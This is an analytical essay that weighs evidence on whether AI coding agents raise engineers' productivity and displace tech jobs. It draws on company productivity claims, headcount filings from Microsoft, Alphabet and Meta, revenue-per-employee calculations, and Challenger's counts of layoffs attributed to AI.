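The most striking examples are rewrites of existing programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer did most of the work with a team's backing. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

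These are real achievements, but a rewrite avoids much of what usually slows engineers down. Nobody has to find out what users want, because the old program already does it. If the expected behavior is unclear, the agent can run the old version to check. Existing tests can also catch many mistakes without a person reading the code, which matters at Bun's pace of nearly 49,000 lines a day.

Michels and colleagues argue that AI's success at a programming task depends more on whether someone can check the result against a complete specification than on how hard the task is. A software rewrite has an unusually complete specification, but engineers building a new Instagram feature don't have one that complete and may learn whether they built the right thing only after people have used it.

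It is also unclear whether the rewrites replaced work that engineers would otherwise have done. GitHub might never have given a team a year or two to do them, in which case the agent made a new project possible and took no work away from anyone. The estimate of saved labour would then be accurate but would not measure lost jobs.

### What the technology companies report

Large technology companies publish impressive figures about their engineers, but rarely with enough detail to interpret them. Michels and colleagues collect statements by the chief executives of Alphabet and Microsoft about how much code AI writes. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai also estimated on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025 that AI had raised engineering velocity, roughly the speed at which teams deliver work, by 10%. Amazon's Andy Jassy wrote in August 2024 that an AI assistant had saved 4,500 developer-years on upgrades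 of old Java programs. Susan Li gave investors Meta's 30% figure.

| Company | Claim | What it measures | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | AI generates 75% of new code (2026) | Share of new code, approved by engineers | How much engineers rewrote, and how long checking took |
| Alphabet | Velocity up 10% (2025) | The company's estimate of engineering speed | The underlying data |
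| Meta | Output per engineer up 30% since the start of 2025 | Output, in an unnamed unit | The unit, and the growth to expect without agents |
| Microsoft | AI writes 20% to 30% of code in some projects (2025) | Share of code | Which projects, and any effect on output |
| Amazon | 4,500 developer-years saved (2024) | Estimated time saved on one kind of maintenance | What the engineers did with the time |

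The share of code that AI writes measures adoption. If an engineer spends an hour working out what to change and five minutes typing the change, AI can write all of the code and still save at most five minutes. Alphabet's share rose from just over a quarter in late 2024 to 75% in 2026, but this does not show that productivity tripled. Amazon's claim is more useful because it is about time, but upgrading old programs favours AI as much as rewriting them does.

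Meta's figure is the closest to the input used in the employment formulas. But Li credited agents with most of the 30%, not all of it, and output per engineer can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if a company lays off its least productive engineers, the average rises even though nobody works faster.

None of the figures in the table subtracts the cost of the AI. Fortune calculated that Meta's heaviest AI user could have cost the company more than $1.4 million in 30 days. That is an extreme case, but high running costs can make even a capable agent a so-so technology.

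### Lines of code, pull requests and guesses

It matters that Meta didn't name its unit of measurement, because every common measure of engineers' output can rise even when they produce no more. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a note published by METR, its researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) works out what this could mean for total output.

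Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. In a standard economic model, an eightfold increase in lines of code then multiplies total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long as it needs to be (Kwa's admittedly shaky central estimate), the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and total output roughly doubles.

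Some of the new code may also be of little value. Kwa mentions a tool that METR staff built to diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another, which nobody would have written by hand. Kwa still thinks agents have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic judged in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the pace of its AI progress. Both views can be true, because that progress also depends on computing power, which coding agents don't supply.

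Pull requests are a better measure than lines of code, since each should be a finished piece of work that somebody has accepted. But in a sample of about 2,000 public pull requests, Hua found that authors had merged 95% themselves and that 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge without anyone else's approval shows only that the developer considered the work done. Review inside Microsoft is presumably stricter, but counting pull requests still favors small, frequent ones and may miss added complexity, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge.

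Asking engineers directly avoids these units but brings back the problem of misjudged speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The difference may be because people use AI for many tasks that were not worth doing before.

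Even the lower answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents answered ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR (2026) studied records of seven of its staff using Claude Code and estimated that they finished the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The researcher treats this as a soft upper limit on the overall gain, because people give Claude Code the tasks that suit it.

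Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* and found that most teams use no objective measure of productivity or quality.

### Why faster coding adds less to total output

Even a perfectly measured gain in coding speed would overstate the gain to the company, because engineers do many other things. An engineer who works 40 hours a week might spend 30% of them, or 12 hours, writing code and the other 28 on meetings, design, review, testing and waiting. If AI makes the coding twice as fast, the same work takes 6 + 28 = 34 hours, so she can do 40 ÷ 34 ≈ 1.18 times as much in a full week, a gain of 18%.

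For a coding share s and a coding speed g times the old one, the rule is:

total output = old output ÷ (1 − s + s/g)

| Share of time spent coding | Coding 2 times as fast | 5 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +11% | +19% | +25% |
| 30% | +18% | +32% | +43% |
| 50% | +33% | +67% | +100% |

If coding takes 30% of a 40-hour week, even instant coding adds only 43% to output, because the other 28 hours of work remain. The rule assumes that every piece of work needs coding and other tasks in fixed proportions. Engineers can partly avoid this limit by doing more of the work AI speeds up, such as building three prototypes instead of debating one design. Under the model behind Kwa's 2.8, doubling coding speed at a 30% share adds 23% instead of 18%. If AI also cut the other 28 hours by a tenth, the gain under the fixed-proportions rule would be 28%.

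But faster coding can also create more work elsewhere, because someone has to read what the agent wrote. Bhati (2026) argues in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* that human review becomes the limit once an agent can produce ten plausible changes an hour. Using telemetry from Faros AI, a company that tracks engineering work, Michels and colleagues report that the time teams spend on code review rose by 441%. In Faros's panel of 22,000 developers, bugs per developer also grew several times faster than productivity. These data have no control group, so they can't show that AI caused the whole increase, but they make it hard to believe that the time saved on coding is pure gain.

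Agents can write tests too, but Michels and colleagues note that AI-written tests often run without errors yet catch few faults, since a model tends to write tests that confirm its own code. Engineers may then have to fix code months after merging it. That could be harder if they never fully understood the code, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

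Waiting for the AI can also take up time. One senior engineer at Microsoft told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that a coding assignment often took five to ten clarifying prompts and several more to deal with errors, with each round taking 10 to 15 minutes. This engineer filled the gaps with reviews and meetings, but someone with less other work might just wait.

If extra review and rework add three hours to the 34 hours, the gain drops from 18% to 8%. With six extra hours it disappears, even though coding is still twice as fast. Uneven adoption also lowers the company-wide gain. In the Copilot experiments, 30% to 40% of developers never tried the tool. If only 60% of a company's engineers use AI and each gains 18%, the average gain across all its engineers is about 11%.

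The 24% gain measured among keen adopters at Microsoft is therefore consistent with a smaller gain across the company. If the amount of work is fixed, a company of 1,000 engineers who each produce 18% more needs about 850 of them, so AI displaces about 150. If extra review and rework hold the gain to 8%, the company needs about 925 and AI displaces about 75. An executive who looked only at coding speed would see it double in both cases, conclude that 500 engineers could do the work, and cut far too many.

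## What do the companies' headcount figures show?

Headcounts at the large technology companies have not all fallen, as they would if output per engineer rose and the amount of work stayed fixed. In the year to June 2026, Alphabet's headcount grew by 6% to a record, while Microsoft's fell by 2%. Meta's fell by 1%, or by about 11% excluding people who had already been laid off but were still counted. Engineers at all three companies use AI heavily to write code, and Alphabet still grew, so heavy use evidently doesn't force a large company to shrink within a year or two.

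### Totals since the hiring boom

Most of these figures start from the pandemic hiring boom. Amazon employed 798,000 people at the end of 2019 and 1.608 million two years later, according to *Despite 4 Years of Mass-Layoffs at Alphabet & Amazon, Headcount Rose* (Richter, 2026). Richter puts Alphabet's growth during its own boom at 60%. The table shows headcounts since then, mostly from company filings. The annual figures are for December, except Microsoft's, which are for June because its financial year ends then.

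| | Highest before 2025 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 228,000 (2024) | 228,000 | 228,000 | 223,000 (June 2026) |
| Alphabet | about 190,000 (2022) | 183,323 | 190,820 | 198,933 (June 2026) |
| Amazon | 1,608,000 (2021) | 1,556,000 | 1,576,000 | 1,576,000 (December 2025) |
| Meta | about 86,000 (2022) | about 74,000 | 78,865 | 75,472 (June 2026) |

Meta's earlier headcount peak comes from Condia's *Meta's $51B Q3 report signals major talent restructure ahead* (2025). Its 2024 headcount is calculated from the 6% growth that Meta (2026) reported for 2025.

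Apple seems to have avoided the swing. Poleg's *The Post-Hiring-Boom Scorecard* compares Apple and the four companies in the table with their own highest headcounts since 2016, and finds that only two of the five ended 2025 below their peak. Those two must be Amazon and Meta, so Apple ended 2025 with at least as many people as in any earlier year since 2016.

Amazon's total headcount fell by 83,000 over 2022 and 2023, then rose by 51,000 over the next two years. Warehouse and delivery workers make up most of that total, so it can stay steady even when the number of office staff changes a lot. If a fifth of Amazon's employees had office jobs, the company could cut one in ten of those jobs, more than 31,000, and keep its total unchanged by adding 2.5% to its warehouse and delivery staff. The total could also shrink because robots replaced warehouse workers, even while Amazon hired more engineers.

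### Who left Microsoft

Microsoft's figures are more useful because the company reports headcount by function. The figures below come from its *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual report to US regulators, and from GeekWire (2025), which reported the previous year's changes.

| | June 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 | Change over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 86,000 | 89,000 | 89,000 | +3% |
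| Product research and development | 81,000 | 80,000 | 77,000 | −5% |
| Sales and marketing | 45,000 | 44,000 | 43,000 | −4% |
| General and administration | 16,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 | −13% |
| Total | 228,000 | 228,000 | 223,000 | −2% |

Product research and development is the closest thing to a count of engineers that any of these companies offers, although it presumably includes some people who don't write code. It accounts for 3,000 of the 5,000 jobs that disappeared in the latest year, which looks like evidence that coding agents are replacing engineers. But it was already one of Microsoft's largest groups. In percentage terms, administration shrank faster, and sales shrank almost as fast. If coding agents were the main cause, one would expect engineers to stand out more. (AI may also be reducing the need for administrators and salespeople, but then the cause would be something other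 than coding agents.)

Microsoft rounds each figure to the nearest thousand, so small differences between these rows mean little. The reported fall of 3,000 in research and development could be an actual fall of about 2,000 to 4,000, and the two-year fall in administration could be between 6% and 18%.

The decline is also smaller than a simple calculation would predict. If AI raised the output of all 80,000 research and development staff by 8% and the amount of work stayed fixed, Microsoft would need about 74,000 of them. It still had 77,000. The company may have found more software worth building, or it may be adjusting slowly, since its rollout of command-line agents began less than six months before the count. The headcount is compatible with either explanation, and with a company-wide gain of less than 8%.

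Operations headcount stayed at 89,000, but this category covers product support, consulting, manufacturing and distribution as well as data centre operations. AI could be reducing the number of support staff while new data centres add technicians, leaving the total flat.

Next year's figures may be harder to interpret. On 2 July 2026, two days after the latest count, Microsoft announced the Microsoft Frontier Company, a unit with more than 6,000 people and $2.5 billion that will place engineers inside customers' businesses to help build AI systems. GeekWire reports that most of its staff come from existing engineering and customer-facing teams. If half of them came from product development and Microsoft started counting them under operations, where its consultants already are, then even with no job losses, the research and development headcount would fall by another 3,000, as much as in the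 whole previous year.

The June count also predates the 4,800 job cuts that Microsoft announced on 6 July and the departure that month of thousands of US employees who took voluntary retirement. The company's total will probably fall further unless it hires many people.

### Meta and Alphabet in opposite directions

Meta and Alphabet both earn most of their revenue from advertising and are spending heavily on AI. Their headcounts were both growing at the end of September 2025 but have since diverged.

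| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 78,450 | 190,167 |
| December 2025 | 78,865 | 190,820 |
| March 2026 | 77,986 | 194,668 |
| June 2026 | 75,472 | 198,933 |

Meta's reported headcount fell by about 3,400, or 4%, between December and June. The June figure in Meta (2026) still includes the roughly 8,000 people affected by the May layoffs, so other departures must have outnumbered hires by about 3,400 before most of those layoffs were counted. Without those 8,000 people, Meta had about 67,500 employees in June, 14% fewer than in December.

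Meta's spending on research and development rose 67%, to $21.7 billion, between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while its headcount fell by 1%. Some of this spending paid for computing, but the cost of paying employees in shares also rose by 58%.

Alphabet added 11,830 people in the year to June 2026, more than a third of them in the last three months (Alphabet, 2026). AI generates 75% of Alphabet's new code, so a company can generate most of its new code with AI and still add staff.

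Alphabet doesn't break this growth down by function, but it reports employee compensation by business in its quarterly filing (Alphabet, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, compensation was 26% higher than a year earlier at Google Cloud, which rents computing power and sells software to businesses, and 9% higher at Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube. Pay can rise without any hiring, and Alphabet warns that compensation may not track headcount because of share awards. Still, the gap suggests that much of the hiring was for the cloud business, whose revenue grew by 82%.

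If Alphabet's headcount grew because customers wanted more computing power for AI and Google hired people to sell and run it, that growth is weak evidence that productivity gains create jobs. The company might have hired just as many people, or more, if its engineers still wrote all their code by hand.

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together employed about 491,000 people in June 2025 and 497,000 a year later. The second figure includes about 8,000 people whom Meta had laid off but who had not yet left. Without them it is about 489,000, so combined headcount barely changed, and whether it rose or fell depends on whether they are counted.

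### Revenue per employee

People often use revenue per employee as a proxy for output per worker. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion and 228,000 employees in its 2025 financial year, or about $1.24 million per employee. In its 2026 financial year it had revenue of $331.8 billion and 223,000 employees, or about $1.49 million per employee, which is 20% more per employee than the year before.

Most of this increase came from the top of the fraction. With logs, the two parts add up exactly:

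change in log revenue per employee = change in log revenue − change in log headcount

0.186 = 0.164 − (−0.022)

Revenue growth accounts for 0.164 of the 0.186, or roughly seven-eighths, and the smaller headcount accounts for the rest. If Microsoft had kept all 228,000 people and earned the same revenue, its revenue per employee would still have been $1.46 million.

The 20% increase in revenue per employee is not evidence that coding agents had the same effect across the company, though it is close to the 24% by which early adopters of the agents at Microsoft raised their output of merged pull requests. Revenue can grow for many reasons unrelated to how much each engineer produces. The increase also depends slightly on which headcount is used. Revenue builds up over a year, but Microsoft counts its staff on the last day. Dividing by the average of the opening and closing headcounts gives an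 increase of 19%.

Applying the same calculation to Alphabet and Meta gives the following changes. Microsoft's figures compare full financial years, while the others compare the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025.

| | Revenue | Headcount | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +18% | −2% | +20% |
| Alphabet | +24% | +6% | +17% |
| Meta, as reported | +28% | −1% | +29% |
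| Meta, without people already laid off | +28% | −11% | +44% |

Revenue per employee can be misleading around a layoff. Meta's revenue is the same in both of its rows, but its revenue per employee rises by 29% or 44% depending on when 8,000 people leave the count. Software keeps earning money long after engineers write it, so if a company dismissed a tenth of its engineers, most customers would still pay the next month. Revenue per employee would jump even though nobody had worked any faster, and any harm from losing the engineers might take years to reduce revenue.

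Revenue can also grow because prices rise. Meta showed 14% more ads in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each one. Together, these increases raised its advertising revenue by about 28%, with nearly half of the growth coming from higher prices. Some of the price increase may reflect engineers' work, because advertisers pay more for ads that reach the right people. It may also reflect a strong economy or less competition, and revenue figures can't be used to separate these causes. Exchange rates also affect revenue. Meta (2026) reported first-quarter revenue growth of 33%, but only 29% at constant exchange rates. That four-point difference is larger than the contribution of Microsoft's smaller headcount to growth in its revenue per employee.

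A change in a company's mix of businesses can also change its revenue per employee. Google Cloud's revenue roughly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and its share of Alphabet's revenue rose from 15% to 24%. Cloud computing needs more staff for each dollar of revenue than advertising does. In the second quarter, Google Cloud spent 28 cents of each dollar of revenue on employees' pay, while Google Services spent 13 cents. As Alphabet shifts toward the cloud, its revenue per employee could fall even if every employee became more productive.

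Pay at Google Cloud fell from 40 cents per dollar of revenue to 28 cents in a single year, while its other costs rose by 71%. Customers were paying for chips, electricity and buildings as well as engineers' work, so the fall in pay relative to revenue may overstate any gain in productivity. Alphabet also began to record revenue in that quarter from agreements to supply customers with TPU systems, which contain AI chips it designs. Selling hardware can add a lot of revenue per employee even if employees don't write more software.

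Data centres probably distort the measure most. The next table shows each company's physical assets per employee. Alphabet's assets include some leased property and Meta's don't, so it is more useful to compare each company across the two dates than to compare the companies with each other.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, total assets of this kind | $262 billion | $339 billion |
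| Alphabet, per employee | $1.37 million | $1.70 million |
| Meta, total assets of this kind | $176 billion | $226 billion |
| Meta, per employee | $2.24 million | $2.99 million |

In six months, physical assets per employee grew by about a quarter at Alphabet and a third at Meta. Workers with more equipment usually bring in more revenue, but revenue per employee doesn't separate the equipment's contribution from the workers' or subtract the equipment's cost. Meta's operating income per employee fell by about 7% over the year in which its revenue per employee rose by 29%. Without legal charges and severance pay, operating income per employee would have risen, but only by about 10%.

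Acquisitions can raise or lower revenue per employee. If a company with 200,000 employees and $1.5 million of revenue per employee buys a games studio with 10,000 employees and $0.5 million of revenue per employee, its average drops by 3%, though everyone does the same work as before. Poleg lists most of these problems, along with outsourcing and differences in how companies define their workforce, as reasons not to treat revenue per employee as a measure of worker output or of AI's effects.

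### Who is missing from the count

Outsourcing affects headcount as well as revenue per employee. Alphabet's research and development costs include fees for consulting and outsourced services that support its engineers, but its 198,933 employees don't include the other firms' workers who provide these services. If AI lets Alphabet's engineers do work it used to outsource, the first people to lose work will be at those firms, and Alphabet's headcount won't fall.

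Location matters because an engineering job can move abroad. Microsoft's US workforce shrank by 4,000 in the year to June 2026, or about 3%, while its international workforce shrank by 1,000, or about 1%. But Microsoft doesn't publish location and function together, so its filing doesn't show how many of the 3,000 jobs lost in research and development were in the United States. All of them could have been, or the US losses could have been mostly in sales and administration.

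In a headcount, a graduate and a star researcher also each count as one employee. HR Dive (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers within months in 2025, with some pay offers reaching $100 million. Fifty people are less than 0.1% of Meta's headcount, but their pay could have covered the salaries of many graduates.

A Google executive told employees in August 2025 that the company had removed 35% of the managers who oversaw small teams, according to Richter. Even a change that large does not show up in Alphabet's total headcount, because the company was hiring other people at the same time. Some of the managers may also have stayed on as ordinary engineers, which would leave the headcount unchanged.

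The clearest case of hidden turnover comes from a smaller company, Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software. In July 2024 it announced that it would lay off 1,800 people, about a tenth of its staff, and hire 1,800 others, partly to speed up its work on AI. The plan would have left its headcount unchanged. Richter notes that the hiring lagged behind the layoffs, so for a while the headcount would also have exaggerated the planned net change.

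### Compared with what?

Testing for an offset in the first sense requires the number of technical staff and an estimate of what that number would have been without AI. Microsoft publishes a figure close to the first number, but Alphabet publishes only its total headcount. The table shows estimates of the second number under three assumptions about how staff would have grown in the year to June 2026.

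| Without AI tools, staff would have | Microsoft, research and development | Alphabet, all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 3,000 too few | 11,800 extra |
| Grown half as fast as revenue | 10,000 too few | 10,800 too few |
| Grown as fast as revenue | 17,000 too few | 33,500 too few |

The last row is surely too pessimistic. Much of the revenue growth came from selling AI, and headcount at these companies normally grows more slowly than revenue. In the year to September 2025, Alphabet's revenue grew by 16% and its headcount by 5%, about a third as fast. If that ratio had held in the year to June 2026, Alphabet would have had about 201,000 employees, only 2,000 more than it did.

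This benchmark is more sensible than the ones in the table, and it suggests that any recent slowdown in Alphabet's hiring relative to its revenue has been small. But one year is a poor guide to what is normal, and Alphabet's engineers were already using AI that year. If AI was already holding back hiring, the benchmark is too low. Microsoft's figures at least make it hard to argue that productivity gains have led to more research and development jobs. The number of these jobs fell two years in a row while revenue grew quickly, so the gains offset displacement in the first sense only if Microsoft would have cut at least as many without AI. That is possible after such a large hiring boom, but headcount data alone can't establish it.

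Headcount figures are even less able to establish the second sense, that AI causes no additional layoffs. Alphabet could have grown despite almost any number of layoffs if it hired enough other people, and Meta's decline before May could have come entirely from resignations and slower hiring.

Company totals give almost no evidence about the third sense, in which the people who lose out find comparable work. Alphabet added nearly 12,000 people in the year to June 2026, several thousand more than Meta laid off in May, but its headcount would be the same whether it had hired all of the people Meta laid off or none of them.

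## How many layoffs were attributed to AI, and what reasons did companies give?

US employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That is about a fifth of all announced cuts, and 2.6 times the 54,694 blamed on AI in the same months of 2025. The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, and it relies on the reasons employers give. The large technology companies have given very different reasons, sometimes for the same layoff.

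### What the companies announced

Companies explain layoffs in four main ways. Some say AI now does the work, while others say smaller teams are enough because AI makes each person more productive. Some say they want the savings to pay for data centres and chips. Others give reasons unrelated to AI.

| Announced | Company | Jobs | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Microsoft | about 6,000 | Fewer layers of management |
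| July 2025 | Microsoft | about 9,000 | Fewer layers, simpler processes |
| September 2025 | Salesforce | about 4,000 in support | AI does the work |
| October 2025 | Amazon | about 14,000 | Less bureaucracy, and money for its biggest projects |
| January 2026 | Amazon | about 16,000 | Less bureaucracy |
| February 2026 | Block | over 4,000 | Smaller teams are enough with AI |
| April 2026 | Meta | about 8,000 | Efficiency, and savings to offset investment |
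| July 2026 | Microsoft | about 4,800 | Changing customer needs, and a weak Xbox business |

Salesforce is the clearest case of a company saying that AI does the work. Chief executive Marc Benioff said that AI agents had let him cut customer support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. Some of those workers moved to other jobs at Salesforce, so the reduction of about 4,000 overstates layoffs. Because the cuts were in customer support, they are weak evidence about engineers.

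When Jack Dorsey cut over 4,000 of the more than 10,000 jobs at Block, the payments company he runs, he argued that smaller teams were enough. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) lists Block, Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that have cited AI for large cuts.

Meta announced its cut in late April and carried it out in May. *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026) links layoffs like Meta's to companies' wish to lower overheads and invest heavily in AI. But Zuckerberg's remark about one person finishing a big team's project suggests that Meta also thought smaller teams were enough. Higher productivity caused the layoff only to the extent that smaller teams could in fact do the work.

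Microsoft didn't mention AI as a reason for its 2025 layoffs. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the July cut would streamline processes and reduce layers of management (*Microsoft Cuts 9,000 Workers in Second Wave of Major Layoffs*, 2025). The company was not in trouble, since its quarterly net income had just risen 18% to $25.8 billion (Fortune, 2025).

Public records reported in UC Today's *Microsoft Lays Off 9,000 employees* show that only 17% of the people Microsoft laid off at its headquarters that spring were managers. If managers already made up 17% of the staff there, the layoffs left the ratio of managers to other employees unchanged. Removing management layers may have been one aim, but it can't account for most of the job losses.

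### When the explanation changes

Amazon's explanation for its October 2025 layoffs changed within days. In June, chief executive Andy Jassy had said that generative AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce in the coming years, DW reported. On 28 October, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. Senior vice president Beth Galetti told employees in a letter that the company was reducing bureaucracy and moving resources to its "biggest bets", according to Quartz. She also wrote that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, and CRN presented AI as the reason for the cut in its article *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’*. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the decision was not really driven by money or, for the time being, by AI. He attributed it to culture, meaning that the company had added too many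 layers.

These statements don't strictly contradict one another, since Amazon may have removed layers left over from its hiring boom while expecting AI to shrink the workforce later. But anyone who counts layoffs by cause has to assign the 14,000 cuts to a category. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) lists AI as the second most cited reason for cuts that month, after cost-cutting. If the firm attributed all of Amazon's cuts to AI, about a quarter of its AI total for 2025 depends on an explanation that Amazon's chief executive rejected two days later.

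Microsoft's statements changed in the opposite direction, from silence about AI to a denial. In April 2026 it offered voluntary retirement for the first time in its 51-year history. US employees up to the rank of senior director were eligible if their age and years of service added up to at least 70. Quartz (2026) puts the number eligible at about 8,750. More than 30% accepted, so there were at least 2,600 departures that don't count as layoffs.

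On 6 July, Microsoft eliminated about 4,800 roles, mostly in its commercial and Xbox businesses. In *The latest in our company transformation*, Coleman told employees that "the roles eliminated today are not being replaced by AI", but added that AI could now automate some everyday tasks. The Straits Times' *Microsoft AI layoffs* (2026) still counted the cut as part of an "AI-driven" wave, because technology companies were moving investment into AI infrastructure. Both accounts could be right if Microsoft cut the roles to free up money for that investment.

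Coleman also wrote that Microsoft had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the past year. That nearly matches the 4,800 job cuts. A company that becomes more productive can move people instead of laying them off, but companies also move people when a product fails or a department closes, so these moves may have little to do with AI.

### How Challenger counts

Challenger counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. Its researchers use public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive. The total includes some voluntary buyouts, and some of the cuts may never happen. The report also doesn't separate layoffs planned for the near future from later ones (CME Group, 2026).

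Two cases in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' July *Challenger Report* (2026) illustrate how the firm decides which layoffs to attribute to AI. Visa announced a 7% reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger attributed it to AI. After adopting new software, Montefiore, a Bronx hospital system, eliminated the jobs of 12 nurses who checked whether treatments were necessary (utilization review). The nurses' union said AI had replaced them, but hospital leaders called that "misleading". Challenger put those jobs in a separate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

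Montefiore's layoffs, which are outside the AI count, are stronger evidence of replacement than Visa's because both the task and the software can be identified, whereas Visa described a plan. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast think a plan for AI layoffs must specify the work that AI changes. Many announcements would not meet that requirement.

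The AI category probably also combines job cuts made for different reasons. Discussing the March 2026 figures, the firm's chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, said that AI could replace coding functions at technology companies. In other industries, he said, it couldn't replace jobs completely but was still leading to job cuts because companies were shifting their budgets toward it (CFO Dive, 2026). Commenting on the April figures, he said that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves (CBS News, 2026). A job cut can therefore be counted under AI even if AI hasn't raised productivity.

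The table shows the series, with some periods calculated from the firm's running totals.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 75 | 0.01% |
| July–November 2025 | 54,619 | 13% |
| January–April 2026 | 49,135 | 16% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August–September 2026 | 7,423 | 8% |
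| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

Employers blamed AI for 142 job cuts in December 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). In March 2026, they blamed it for 15,341, a quarter of that month's total. The *Challenger Report* (2026) for May lists a record 38,579 cuts attributed to AI.

The monthly swings come from the timing of announcements by a few large employers, not from changes in AI itself. Procter & Gamble may account for most of November's rise. That month, the Ohio-based consumer products maker announced that it would employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply by 2030, and Human Resources Director reports that it gave AI as one reason. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives 16,807 cuts for the whole consumer products sector in November and 15,790 for all employers in Ohio, more than eleven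 times as many as a year earlier. If Challenger attributed most of Procter & Gamble's planned cuts to AI, much of November's AI total consists of jobs that will disappear gradually over four years.

Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts in November, for any reason. They still lead all industries for 2026, with 178,450.

### Why the totals differ

News reports often quote layoff trackers alongside Challenger. Trackers such as Layoffs.fyi list layoffs at technology companies worldwide, whatever the reason, while Challenger covers only US-based employers, in every industry.

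| Count | Employers | Reasons | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, AI | All industries, US | AI | January–November 2026 | 142,393 |
| Challenger, technology | Technology, US | Any | January–November 2026 | 178,450 |
| Munis | Technology | Any | January to late April 2026 | about 92,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | Companies | AI | May 2023–October 2026 | 208,000 |

Challenger counted 85,411 technology layoffs through April, fairly close to the 92,000 that Munis gives. Both totals include every layoff at a technology company, even those at a start-up that ran out of money, so neither measures how many jobs were lost to AI.

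The Goldman Sachs total comes from *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Challenger's equivalent count, from 2023 to October 2026, is about 193,000. The two are close because both include only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI. As Lichtenberg points out, this leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, so neither count would include the 80 engineers whom the hypothetical company didn't hire during its freeze.

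Goldman also estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centres have grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction as a whole. Lichtenberg warns against comparing this figure with the 208,000 layoffs, because the layoff figure is a count of announcements, the construction figure is an estimate relative to a trend, and the construction work ends when the building is finished. The construction jobs also come from investment in AI, so they would not be evidence that productivity gains had offset job losses.

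### Do companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway?

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for a layoff that has other causes. Companies have a motive to do this because investors prefer a layoff that looks like modernisation to one that looks like a correction of past mistakes. Andy Challenger says naming AI can "win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away", and that companies have gone from hedging about AI's role to citing it aggressively.

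Block's shares jumped after Dorsey's announcement, which seems to support this. But Block published its quarterly results the same day, and investors may have welcomed the lower payroll whatever the reason. A proper test would compare how share prices react to AI-attributed layoffs and to other layoffs of similar size.

Companies also have reasons to say less about AI. Andy Challenger told CFO Dive in 2025 that some companies avoided linking layoffs to AI because they "don't want press on it", HR Dive reported. Montefiore had a more specific reason, because its new contract would require it to meet with union leaders if its software counted as AI that replaced workers. Microsoft may also be considering its customers, because it sells AI tools to companies whose employees worry about their own jobs.

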